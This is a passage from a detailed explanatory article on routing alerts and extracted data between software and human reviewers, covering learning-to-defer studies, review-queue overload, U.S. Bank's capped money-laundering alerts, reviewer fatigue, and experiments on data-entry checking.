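| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Without limits, reviewer A would get all three. With them, there are six possible assignments:

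| Classifier | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert 3 | Alert 2 | Alert 1 | 2.40 |
| Alert 2 | Alert 3 | Alert 1 | 2.30 |
| Alert 2 | Alert 1 | Alert 3 | 2.25 |
| Alert 3 | Alert 1 | Alert 2 | 2.20 |
| Alert 1 | Alert 2 | Alert 3 | 2.15 |
| Alert 1 | Alert 3 | Alert 2 | 2.00 |

The best assignment leaves alert 3 to the classifier, even though it is the alert the classifier is least sure of. Sending the reviewers the two alerts the classifier is least sure of, 1 and 3, would get at most 2.30. Taking the alerts in order and giving each to the best decision-maker still free does worse, at 2.25, because reviewer A gets alert 1, which B would have handled nearly as well, and is then unavailable for alert 2, where B is much weaker. The misprinted formula would choose the last row.

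A real team has far too many possible assignments to list. Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds. They warn that solving times can grow exponentially. However, a problem with a simple sum and a fixed limit for each person is a standard transportation problem, which specialised methods solve exactly and quickly.

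### Unequal costs

Because some errors cost more than others, Alves and colleagues weight each past case by the cost of getting it wrong when they train both models. The resulting probabilities give more weight to expensive errors, and for any single alert, the decision-maker with the highest probability has the lowest expected cost.

This doesn't quite work when the solver compares alerts, because it adds up the weighted probabilities as though every alert had the same amount at stake. With the payment costs used earlier, €500 for a missed fraud and €25 for blocking a genuine customer, wrong decisions would cost an average of €262.50 on an alert with a 50% chance of fraud and €48.75 on one with a 5% chance. Raising the weighted probability by ten percentage points is therefore worth about €26 on the first alert and €5 on the second, but the solver counts the two improvements equally. Multiplying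 each weighted probability by the amount at stake would fix this.

### The test with nine simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from real anonymised ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. The reviewers were also simulated, and each analyst's decision is the true answer, flipped with a probability that depends on the application's features and the alert model's score. In the central scenario, the analysts overall wrongly refused about 28% of the genuine applicants among the alerts and missed about 17% of the frauds.

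The alert model learned from the first three months of data. The researchers then gave each later alert to a randomly chosen analyst, which produced a history of about 2,900 decisions per analyst for training the expertise model. In the test, the nine analysts and the classifier each handled about a tenth of the alerts. The six scenarios combine two alert rates with three cost ratios, and each has its own team. The alert model wrongly flagged either 5% or 15% of genuine applicants when the researchers set its threshold. This table gives the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1:

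| Genuine applicants flagged | Missed fraud relative to wrong refusal | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Rival method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 times | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 times | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

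The abstract gives an average cost reduction of 8.4% without a stated baseline, which is close to the average gap of about 9% between DeCCaF and the rival method. In the central scenario (second row), the cost of errors under DeCCaF was 26% lower than with the classifier alone and 15% lower than under random assignment. The 15% is the better measure of what the routing adds, because random assignment used the same people for the same number of cases.

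These figures leave out the reviewers' time. If a missed fraud costs €500, the errors in the central scenario cost €2,290 per 100 alerts for the classifier alone, €2,000 for random assignment and €1,700 for DeCCaF. Reviewing 90 of the 100 alerts at €5 each costs another €450. Random assignment saves only €290 in errors, so the firm would be better off without reviewers. DeCCaF saves €590, which is €140 more than the reviews cost. The firm might do better by sending fewer alerts to people, but the experiment fixed the number in advance.

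The rival method trains a separate model for each reviewer and assigns alerts one at a time, moving to the next-best reviewer when one reaches capacity. Alves and colleagues conclude from its higher costs that modelling the team jointly helps. However, DeCCaF also had the solver, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the solver and how much from joint modelling.

### How well the expertise model knew the analysts

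With the most extreme cost ratio, the expertise model's average AUROC for individual analysts was below 0.5 at both alert rates, so it tended to give higher probabilities to an analyst's wrong decisions than to right ones. A likely reason is that the model had too few examples of missed fraud, the error that dominated the cost. In those scenarios the analysts missed frauds in only 0.3% of alerts, or about nine times in 2,900 decisions.

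DeCCaF was no better than random assignment in one of these two scenarios, but in the other it cut costs by 15%, as much as in the central scenario. Alves and colleagues suggest that a system can still gain in such conditions by choosing well which alerts to leave to the classifier, whose estimates ranked cases fairly well. If so, that gain had little to do with knowing which reviewers are good at which cases.

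Real reviewers would probably be harder to model. The simulated analysts' error rates follow a smooth formula based on features available to the expertise model, and the analysts never learn, tire or change their habits. Each scenario also has only one team of nine analysts. The researchers repeated the test 25 times per scenario with different training histories and capacities, but they never changed the team, so we can't learn much from the results about how the benefit varies between teams.

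### The records a firm would need

Most earlier methods need every reviewer's decision on every training case. Leitão and colleagues consider this unrealistic for fraud teams, which firms hire to review perhaps the most difficult 5% of purchases. If nine reviewers could each handle 58 alerts a day, they could cover 522 alerts by dividing them up, but only 58 if all nine had to decide every alert.

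DeCCaF needs only one decision per alert, but it still needs many alerts. At €36 an hour, a €5 review takes a little over eight minutes, so a reviewer would need about ten weeks to make 2,900 decisions. New reviewers have no past decisions to learn from. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) argues that modelling expertise as Alves and colleagues do may require unrealistic amounts of labelling, and uses prior assumptions about reviewers where data are scarce. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing decisions from the current model and refitting the model to those estimates.

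Filling gaps in this way is risky when the firm did not assign its past cases at random. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud reviewers see the cases on which the model was least confident, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do on others. If a firm has always sent business accounts to one reviewer, it cannot tell from its records whether a colleague would handle them better. DeCCaF's test avoided this problem because cases in its simulated history were assigned at random. Once a firm uses the system, though, new cases are no longer assigned at random, and a reviewer who improves at a type of case the solver never sends them will still not receive it.

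Selective labels also make the expertise model harder to train, because training requires knowing whether each past decision was right. The simulated data include the true outcomes for refused applicants, but a real bank's records don't, so a reviewer who refuses everyone has no visible errors. Leitão and colleagues describe an alternative that learns from the financial result of each decision instead of whether it was correct. A declined purchase counts as zero, and an accepted one counts as the revenue or loss it brings. This method still needs a human decision for every training case.

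Newer methods aim to learn while the system is running. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, by Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, presents a method that lets the pool of experts change over time and uses feedback only on the choice the system made. They prove that, for a given number of classes and experts, the total extra loss compared with a good benchmark rule grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ after $T$ cases. The bound on the extra loss per case falls by a factor of ten when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. A new reviewer or a new fraud pattern could therefore keep losses high for quite a while.

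### Hard cases for the best reviewers

A solver that assigns cases well can make the best reviewers look less accurate than their colleagues. Suppose reviewer A gets 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones right, and reviewer B gets 90% and 60%. If half the cases are hard and they are assigned at random, A is right 87.5% of the time and B 75%. Overall accuracy is highest when A gets all the hard cases and B all the easy ones, but then A is right 80% of the time and B 90%. A manager who compares those two figures will reward B, even though A is more accurate on both kinds of case.

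Alves and colleagues raise this problem themselves, since firms routinely evaluate fraud analysts on their performance. They suggest regularly giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases and comparing people on those. The random cases would also supply the unbiased records that the expertise model needs for retraining. However, some of them will go to less suitable reviewers, so a firm that assigns 10% of alerts at random loses about a tenth of the benefit of routing.

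Random cases make the evaluation fairer, but Reviewer A still spends most of the day on hard cases, which may take longer and be more tiring. A limit on the number of cases per person, as in DeCCaF, doesn't account for this. A firm could set the limit in minutes instead, or cap the number of hard cases per person, and the solver would find the best assignment within those limits.

### A larger simulated team

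*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, provides a public data set for testing such methods. The data set uses the same bank-account applications and adds the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Some depend heavily on the model's score, some look at only a few features, and some are especially likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. Capacity tables list how many cases each analyst can take in a batch and which analysts are absent. The data set includes 300 test scenarios in total. Feedzai (2025) released the data together with OpenL2D, software for generating other synthetic experts.

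FiFAR's results show that matching cases to individual analysts does not always help. FiFAR compared random assignment of the flagged cases with two methods that predict each analyst's errors, one assigning cases one by one and the other optimising a whole batch. With all 50 analysts available, random assignment had the lowest cost in all 16 reported combinations of settings. Its cost ranged from 746 to 768, compared with 765 to 790 for the other two methods and 918 for the model alone.

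The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate which analysts would miss them. Unlike DeCCaF, this batch method predicts the cost of each possible error directly, so it avoids the problem of unequal stakes described above, but that apparently didn't make up for poor estimates. The batch method beat random assignment when the team consisted only of analysts with simpler habits, such as following the model's score. With the standard analysts, whose errors depended on about a dozen features, it again did worse than random assignment. The methods that modelled the analysts did make wrongful refusal rates somewhat more equal between older and younger applicants.

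DeCCaF reported better results a year later with a team of nine analysts rather than 50. The smaller team may be part of the reason, because it leaves more past decisions per analyst, but the methods and settings also differed. A firm with a large team and high turnover would be closer to FiFAR's situation.

### Recorded decisions by real people

The FiFAR paper found only two public data sets of real human decisions that suited this kind of research. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about ten of 170 crowd workers, so the average worker labelled about 87. Neither concerns fraud, and both are small for modelling how individual people decide.

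*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used another set, with 324 chest X-rays read by up to ten radiologists. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled the readings into a single artificial expert. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and the unassisted radiologists, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

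Adding a third option, deferring to the radiologists and showing them the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5% while people read 38% of cases. The best version used only the name of the condition, not the image, so it was in effect a table listing the best of three readers for each of 14 conditions. Such a large gain from a simple table needs to be confirmed on more images. If it holds, a firm could record which of its fraud reviewers do best on each type of alert and assign alerts accordingly, before building anything more complicated.

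In two larger sets of X-rays, ordinary learning to defer beat both the AI and the radiologists, with a lead of one to four percentage points over the better of the two. The radiologists' readings were real, but Sun and colleagues simulated the AI's predictions and the effect of its assistance.

None of these studies routed live cases to people at work. The X-ray studies used existing readings, so radiologists could not react to a different mix of images, and the fraud studies had no human reviewers. A firm that wants to know whether routing helps its team could assign half of each day's alerts with the solver and half at random, with the same reviewers handling both, and compare the total cost of errors and time.

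## What happens when the review queue is overloaded

Matching cases to the right reviewers helps little when there are more cases than the team can review. Suppose the firm sends 8% of its 10,000 daily invoices, or 800, to review. Each review takes five minutes, and each of the twelve reviewers has 6.5 hours a day for reviews. One reviewer can clear 78 invoices a day, so the team can clear 936 and is busy about 85% of the time.

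Then a company that makes billing software for many of the firm's suppliers changes its invoice template, and the share sent to review rises to 14%. The team now gets 1,400 invoices a day and can clear 936, so the backlog grows by 464 every day. After a five-day week, 2,320 invoices are waiting, about two and a half days of work for the whole team. Even if the firm fixes the problem over the weekend, reviewers will have time for only 136 old invoices a day, and the backlog will take 17 working days to clear.

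A team can also fall behind without any change in the invoices. If two of the twelve reviewers are ill, capacity drops to 780, below the ordinary load of 800.

### Waiting times below full load

Invoices can wait for review even when the load is below 100%, because arrival and review times vary. Several doubtful invoices may arrive together, or one may take 20 minutes to review instead of five. Reviewers can't work ahead during a quiet hour, because they have nothing to review yet. They have to catch up later, and they have less spare time for that when the load is higher.

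For a single reviewer who gets invoices at random times, with review times that also vary a good deal (exponentially distributed), the average wait before a review starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewer is busy and $S$ is the average length of a review. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. If all twelve reviewers take work from one shared queue, waits are much shorter, because someone is usually about to finish:

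| Load | Invoices a day | Spare reviews a day | Working days to clear a backlog of 100 | Average wait, shared queue | Average wait, separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 655 | 281 | 0.4 | 0.3 min | 12 min |
| 85% | 800 | 136 | 0.7 | 1.5 min | 29 min |
| 95% | 889 | 47 | 2.1 | 7 min | 95 min |
| 99% | 927 | 9 | 11 | 40 min | 495 min |

An 11% increase in invoices, from 800 to 889, more than triples the wait with either kind of queue. The table also shows that routing each case to the reviewer who suits it best lengthens the wait, because it splits the shared queue into separate ones. Real waits would probably be longer, because invoices tend to arrive in batches, for example at the end of the month.

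### What the firm can do about 464 extra invoices a day

The new template causes most of the extra reviews, so the firm should first train the software to read it. Until the software can do so, the firm has to choose among several responses that all have drawbacks.

The firm can raise the threshold for review and accept more invoices automatically. Suppose 140 of the 1,400 daily invoices contain an error that costs €40, and reviewers find 95% of the errors they see. If the firm accepts the 464 least doubtful invoices and 8% of those are wrong, about 37 errors go through unchecked. Reviewers miss another five among the rest, for a total of 42 errors a day, compared with seven if they reviewed everything. The extra errors cost about €1,410 a day. Reviewing those 464 invoices would have cost €1,392 at €3 each, so the firm loses almost nothing by skipping them.

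But this works only if invoices with higher confidence scores are less likely to contain errors, and scores are often unreliable on an unfamiliar template. If 30% of the 464 invoices were wrong, the errors would cost about €5,600 a day.

The firm can instead shorten reviews to about 3 minutes 20 seconds per invoice, so that reviewers get through all 1,400. With the figures above, this leaves fewer errors than raising the bar for review if the hurried reviewers still find more than 70% of the errors. The firm can check whether they do by putting some invoices with known errors in the queue.

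Letting invoices wait costs little when payment is due in a month. If the overload lasts one week, the backlog grows for five days and shrinks over the next 17, for a total delay of about 25,600 invoice-days. Accepting more invoices without review that week would have cost about €7,050 in extra errors, so waiting is cheaper if a day's delay costs less than about €0.28 per invoice. For card payments, even a wait of hours may be too long, because the merchant may have shipped the goods by then.

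Adding staff avoids both the errors and the delays, but the firm would need 21 reviewers, nine more than it has, to get back to an 85% load. Eighteen could clear 1,404 invoices a day with almost no spare time. The nine extra reviewers would cost about €2,100 a day, and the firm would first have to hire and train them. Overtime is faster to arrange, but each of the twelve current reviewers would have to work more than three extra hours a day.

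When reviewers cannot reach every payment in the queue, the firm should approve the unreviewed payments with a fraud probability below about 4.8% and block the rest. With the payment costs used earlier, blocking is cheaper than approving only above that point. Blocking all unreviewed payments by default would needlessly turn away many genuine customers.

### Rules that take the queue into account

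A fixed threshold sends the same kinds of cases to review whether the queue is empty or full. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies rules that adjust to the queue, using the example of a social network that has to remove harmful posts. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

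Their rule compares the harm a review could prevent with the congestion it would add. A post goes to review when

$$\beta\, r\, \ell \ge Q.$$

Here $r$ is the expected loss per period if the software decides alone, $\ell$ is the number of periods the post will have viewers, and $Q$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight $\beta$ sets how much errors count relative to delays. If $r$ is 0.1, $\ell$ is 100 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the post goes to review only when at most five similar posts are waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can handle each type.

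Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation that alternated between 4,000 periods with nine reviewers and 1,000 periods with two. Posts arrived faster than even nine reviewers could handle. The rule's losses stayed close to those of a benchmark that accounted for the limited capacity, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of the five used the expected number of posts and reviewers in every period, but not the number of posts actually waiting.

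A second simulation showed a weakness of such rules when the system also has to learn from the reviews. One type of post was harmful 95% of the time, but the system hadn't learned this yet. Posts of another type stayed visible longer and always took priority, so reviewers never saw a post of the harmful type and the system never learned to remove it. Lykouris and Weng solved this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the system has too little data on. An overloaded invoice team might need a similar exception for rare templates.

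*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model that answers questions and can pass them to an expert. A question goes to the expert only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for the review plus the penalty for the delay it causes to later questions. In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. A question arrives every round, but the expert finishes a review in only 35% of rounds.

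If waiting carried no penalty, the system should pass on any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. With the waiting penalty, the paper's formulas give a last-round threshold of about 69% when the queue is empty, 35% when four questions are waiting and 9% when seven are. With seven questions in the queue, which holds at most eight, the system therefore gives answers that are probably wrong, because the penalty for the delay would be larger than the penalty for the error.

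The system also has to estimate how reliable the model is, using only the answers it sends to the expert. If the first few reviews happen to make a type of answer look more reliable than it is, the system may stop sending that type and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

They measured confidence by the agreement among 20 answers to each question. On medical exam questions, when all 20 agreed, a model of about four billion parameters was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A rule that took the agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning rule. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, that rule worked about as well as their standard learning rule.

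Both papers simulate the queue and assume that reviewers are always right. The results are good evidence that a rule should respond to a backlog, but they don't show how much a real team would gain.

### Alert limits at U.S. Bank

Raising the threshold for review when reviewers are busy can be illegal where the law requires a firm to look for certain cases. American banks must monitor transactions for money laundering and file suspicious activity reports. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce a certain number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until 2014. The software ran 22 queries on the bank's transactions, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most.

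The caps let the bank manage with few investigators. In 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. The U.S. Department of Justice found that the bank had acknowledged in documents as early as 2005 that staffing levels determined the caps. In a 2009 memo, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% rise in alerts.

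The bank knew it was missing suspicious transactions because, from 2007, investigators tested the limits by reviewing samples of transactions that fell just below them. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in the past year's tests had led to a suspicious activity report. Under the cost rule, a case just below the cut-off should be barely worth reviewing, so a 50% rate meant the cut-off was clearly in the wrong place. The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps.

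The 50% suspicious rate applies only to transactions close to the alert limits, not to everything the bank ignored. When the bank later re-examined its transactions, mostly for six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity it had missed because of the alert limits. Counting activity missed through other failures, it filed more than 2,000 late reports on over $700 million.

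Besides capping alerts, the bank blocked repeat alerts. If an account had produced an alert in the past 90 days, the same query could not produce another for that account, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In another review, of wire transfers, more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, although the count may include duplicates. The bank had examined fewer than 100 of those customers for suspicious activity.

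FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank. The total across four US authorities was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The bank's parent company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as accurate in its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2020, FinCEN imposed a $450,000 penalty on the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, for failing to prevent the violations. US authorities had announced an action against Wachovia Bank over the same practice in 2010, while U.S. Bank's caps were in place.

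Compliance Services Group describes a later FinCEN order about a bank whose analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day. If each analyst reviewed that many in an eight-hour day, they had less than five minutes per alert. The officer in charge then reduced the number of alerts they had to review, without sufficient risk-based justification.

The queue rules described above would reduce reviews much as a monthly cap does, but automatically. They choose the cases to skip more carefully, but a regulator could still object that staffing decides how much suspicious activity the bank finds. A bank that used such a rule would need to exempt the alerts it has a duty to investigate, and to hire more investigators if the threshold for review stayed high for long.

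### Reviewers who get tired

An overloaded team may also become less accurate. Each of the firm's reviewers handles about 67 invoices when the team reviews 800 a day, and about 117 if it tries to review all 1,400. A system built as if reviewers' accuracy were fixed will keep sending them cases late in the day, even when the software might decide those cases better.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model accuracy as a curve that depends on how many cases a person has handled in a session. It rises briefly while the person warms up, then falls:

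$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - m)}}.$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the number of cases handled so far, $m$ is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its minimum, and $k$ sets how fast accuracy falls. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 200 cases, has a peak of 100% and a minimum of 70%, with $m = 75$ and $k = 0.1$. On that curve, accuracy is about 91% after 67 cases and 70% after 117. The curve is only an illustration, and the firm's reviewers might tire much more slowly.

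The system uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries out decisions and learns from their results. Its decision on each case depends on the image and the number of cases the person has already handled. It must also keep the share of cases it sends to people within set limits. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four image collections: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and photographs that convey emotions. On a 100-point measure of accuracy across all levels of coverage, it beat the best competing method by 3.0 points on everyday objects and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others.

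The advantage depended on how fast people tired. When the researchers trained every method for a specific pattern of fatigue, the advantage on everyday objects was 0.8 points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 when they tired at a normal rate and 5.0 when they tired rapidly.

The reviewers were simulated and followed the same type of curve in training and testing, which favours the method. Another test used a published curve for radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but the answers were still simulated. In the model, every case is equally tiring and reviewers do not recover during a session, even if they take a break.

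Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, use a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next, to combine the current case with the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. Their system does not assume a particular curve. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time, on photographs, chest X-rays and abusive posts.

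For the photographs, they simulated three reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people who had labelled the same kind of image. Here is the accuracy of the whole system, in per cent:

| Reviewer | Ordinary learning to defer | With the reviewer's record |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Second | 91.5 | 93.7 |
| Third | 93.9 | 94.8 |

They then replaced the simulated answers with 200 recorded answers from each of the three people. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is better evidence than simulation alone, because real people make more mistakes on difficult images. But the accuracy curves used in training appear to come from the same recorded answers, so the test was easier than a test on new people would be.

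For the X-rays, the fatigue pattern came from a study of radiologists over a working week. The system's average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 in a general group and from 0.774 to 0.806 in an emergency department. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so a hospital should expect a smaller gain. For the abusive posts, they invented the changes in reviewers' accuracy, and the gains were about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

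A reviewer's recent record mattered little when reviewers behaved as they had in training. Withholding it from the system lowered accuracy on the photographs by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned when in a session each reviewer became less accurate. A firm might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple table of reviewers' accuracy by time of day. The record was more useful when a reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

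Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely sends cases to a tired reviewer cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers. Neither study includes a queue, so neither tests what happens when the cases withheld from a tired reviewer go to colleagues who are already behind.

### Automated first review

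A firm could have a language-model agent examine the flagged cases first and close those that seem harmless. Every case the agent closes is an automatic decision, so it counts towards coverage, and any error in it counts towards selective risk.

The agent would have to close 600 invoices to bring the queue from 1,400 down to the usual 800. The firm could instead change the threshold to accept the 600 invoices with the highest confidence scores. If those contain 50 errors and the 600 that the agent closes contain 30, the agent saves €800 a day. If the agent's 600 contain 60 errors, changing the threshold would be better.

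Closing 600 invoices may still not be enough, because the agent will probably close the easy ones. Reviewing all 1,400 would take 7,000 minutes. If the 600 easy ones account for three minutes each, the other 800 would take 5,200 minutes, or 6.5 minutes each. The team has only 4,680 minutes a day, so the backlog would keep growing.

The agent's certainty is weak evidence that it was right to close a case. In tests by Saketos and colleagues, when a model gave the same answer to a medical question 20 times, that answer was still wrong about a fifth of the time. Those models were small and the questions were not alerts, so a current agent's error rate could be much lower. The agent may also repeat the extraction software's mistakes, especially if both use the same model.

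A firm can measure the agent's errors the way U.S. Bank tested its limits, by having reviewers examine a random sample of the cases the agent closed. If they check 60 of the 600 each day, they will check 1,200 in 20 working days. If 60 of those 1,200 contain errors, the agent's error rate is about 5%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The checks take 300 minutes a day, most of one reviewer's time, so a firm with a long backlog may be tempted to drop them.

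## How people check a machine's reading

Sending a doubtful field to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices when the value is wrong. How often reviewers notice depends partly on whether they see the machine's answer before reading the document.

### Confirm, correct or type afresh

Suppose the software reads an invoice total of €34 as €84, and the field goes to a reviewer. The firm can show the value next to the image and have the reviewer confirm or reject it. It can let the reviewer correct the value in an editable box. Or it can hide the value, have the reviewer type the total from the image, and have the software compare the two.

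| Method | What the reviewer does | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Compares value and image, presses a key | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Correct | Compares value and image, retypes the wrong part | The same, plus new typing mistakes |
| Type afresh | Types the whole value from the image | Mistakes that reviewer and machine share, and mismatches that someone settles wrongly |

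Typing takes longer but gives the firm two independent readings. Suppose 1,000 doubtful fields include 100 misreadings, and each error that gets through costs €40, as before. Reviewers who see the machine's value take a minute per field, which costs €0.60, and miss 20% of the misreadings. The firm pays €600 for reviews and €800 for the 20 remaining errors, a total of €1,400.

Reviewers who type from scratch might need 80 seconds, or €0.80, and mistype 1% of the fields. About 109 fields then fail to match the machine's reading. A colleague settles each mismatch for another €0.60 and gets 5% of them wrong. The typing costs €800, settling the mismatches costs €65, and the roughly five remaining errors cost about €220, for a total of roughly €1,085.

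On these assumptions, typing is cheaper if reviewers who see the machine's value miss more than about 12% of the errors. They seem likely to, since *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other disciplines. But if only 20 of the 1,000 fields are wrong, showing the value costs €760 and typing costs about €880. A firm could therefore show the value for most fields and hide it for those that are often wrong or expensive to get wrong, such as bank account numbers.

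### Experiments on data entry

Medical researchers and psychologists copy many paper questionnaires into computers, so they have tested ways to check the entries. In visual checking, someone types the data once and compares the entries with the paper by eye. In double entry, someone types everything twice, the computer lists the mismatches, and someone resolves them by looking at the paper.

In one experiment, 215 students with no experience of data entry learned one of three methods, chosen at random, and typed up 30 data sheets. Each sheet had 42 entries. Here are the averages, without six students who made catastrophic mistakes such as entering whole scales in the wrong order:

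| Method | Minutes | Errors per student | Share of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry, no check | 30.6 | 11.59 | 0.92% |
| Visual checking | 37.2 | 10.21 | 0.81% |
| Double entry | 48.1 | 0.38 | 0.03% |

Visual checking took 6.6 minutes longer than not checking, and the small drop in errors may be due to chance. Double entry took 17.5 minutes longer than single entry and removed about 11 errors, or one for every 94 seconds of extra work. The double-entry group also saw computer warnings about values outside the allowed range, so some of the benefit may have come from those.

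These students were checking their own typing, whereas an invoice reviewer checks a reading they didn't produce. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) came closer to that situation in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They entered 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and had 412 students find and correct the errors. They randomly assigned the students to double entry, visual checking, reading the data aloud with a partner or reading it aloud alone. Double entry was again by far the most accurate. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry, and for one type of data it was more accurate than visual checking.

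Whenever students in the double-entry group left an error, they had made the two sets of entries match, sometimes by adding a new mistake. Invoice reviewers could easily do the same. A reviewer who types €34 and then learns that the software read €84 may change the entry to €84 without looking at the image again. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person settle the mismatches. For invoices, that person should see the image and both values, but not which one came from the software.

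The benefit of double entry looks smaller in real medical research. Garza and colleagues pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008 and found error rates of 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. The rate for double entry was about half the rate for single entry, whereas in the experiment with 215 students double entry cut errors by a factor of 30. The pooled figures come from different studies with different forms and staff, and differences in how researchers count errors can alone change a rate by a factor of two or more.

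Copying is also easier than finding the right thing to copy. When staff extracted data from patients' medical records, the pooled error rate was 6.57%. An invoice reviewer does both, since the total may be legible but hard to tell from the subtotal. If two reviewers both type the subtotal, their entries will match and the error will be missed, so double entry works best when each field has a clear written definition.

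Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what the data are for. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found entry errors in all four of the drug trials it examined. Double entry reduced them but had little effect on the trials' conclusions. One wrong number among thousands usually makes little difference to a trial average, but in accounts payable it can lead to a wrong payment.

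### A machine as one of the typists

Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, compared single and double manual entry to a scanner that stopped for a person whenever it could not interpret an answer. They used questionnaires from 200 Danish hip patients. In 21,608 checkbox fields, the scanner with human help made one error, double entry made one, and single entry made eight. In 297 handwritten digits, the scanner with human help made three errors, double entry made one, and single entry made two, which is too few to rank the methods.

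A person had to resolve 0.25% to 2.22% of the checkbox questions, depending on the questionnaire, and 20 of the 99 handwritten numbers. Coverage was therefore far higher for checkboxes than for handwriting, with no more errors than double entry. The researchers rechecked the paper questionnaires only where the three methods disagreed, so they could not have found an error that all three shared.

None of these experiments had people check what a language model extracted from an invoice. A language model's wrong values tend to be well formed, so reviewers who see them might miss more errors than the students did. That would strengthen the case for hiding the value, but it is a guess.

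### Addresses that sorting machines cannot read

Since 1994, the US Postal Service has had people type in what its machines could not read. When a sorting machine fails to read an address, it sends an image to a remote encoding centre, where a reviewer types in the missing information. The machine can then print a barcode on the letter and sort it with the rest.

In the 1990s, sorting machines read fewer than half the addresses, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). They now read about 99%, and only one of the 55 centres, in Salt Lake City, remains open. The table combines figures from USPS, The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) and The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. The daily figures for 1997 and 2015 are annual totals divided by 365.

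| Year | Images a day | Centres | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52 million | 55 | about 32,000 at the peak |
| 2015 | 5.5 million | 1 | over 1,600 |
| 2022 | 3 million | 1 | about 870 |
| 2024 | 2.3 million | 1 | over 730 |

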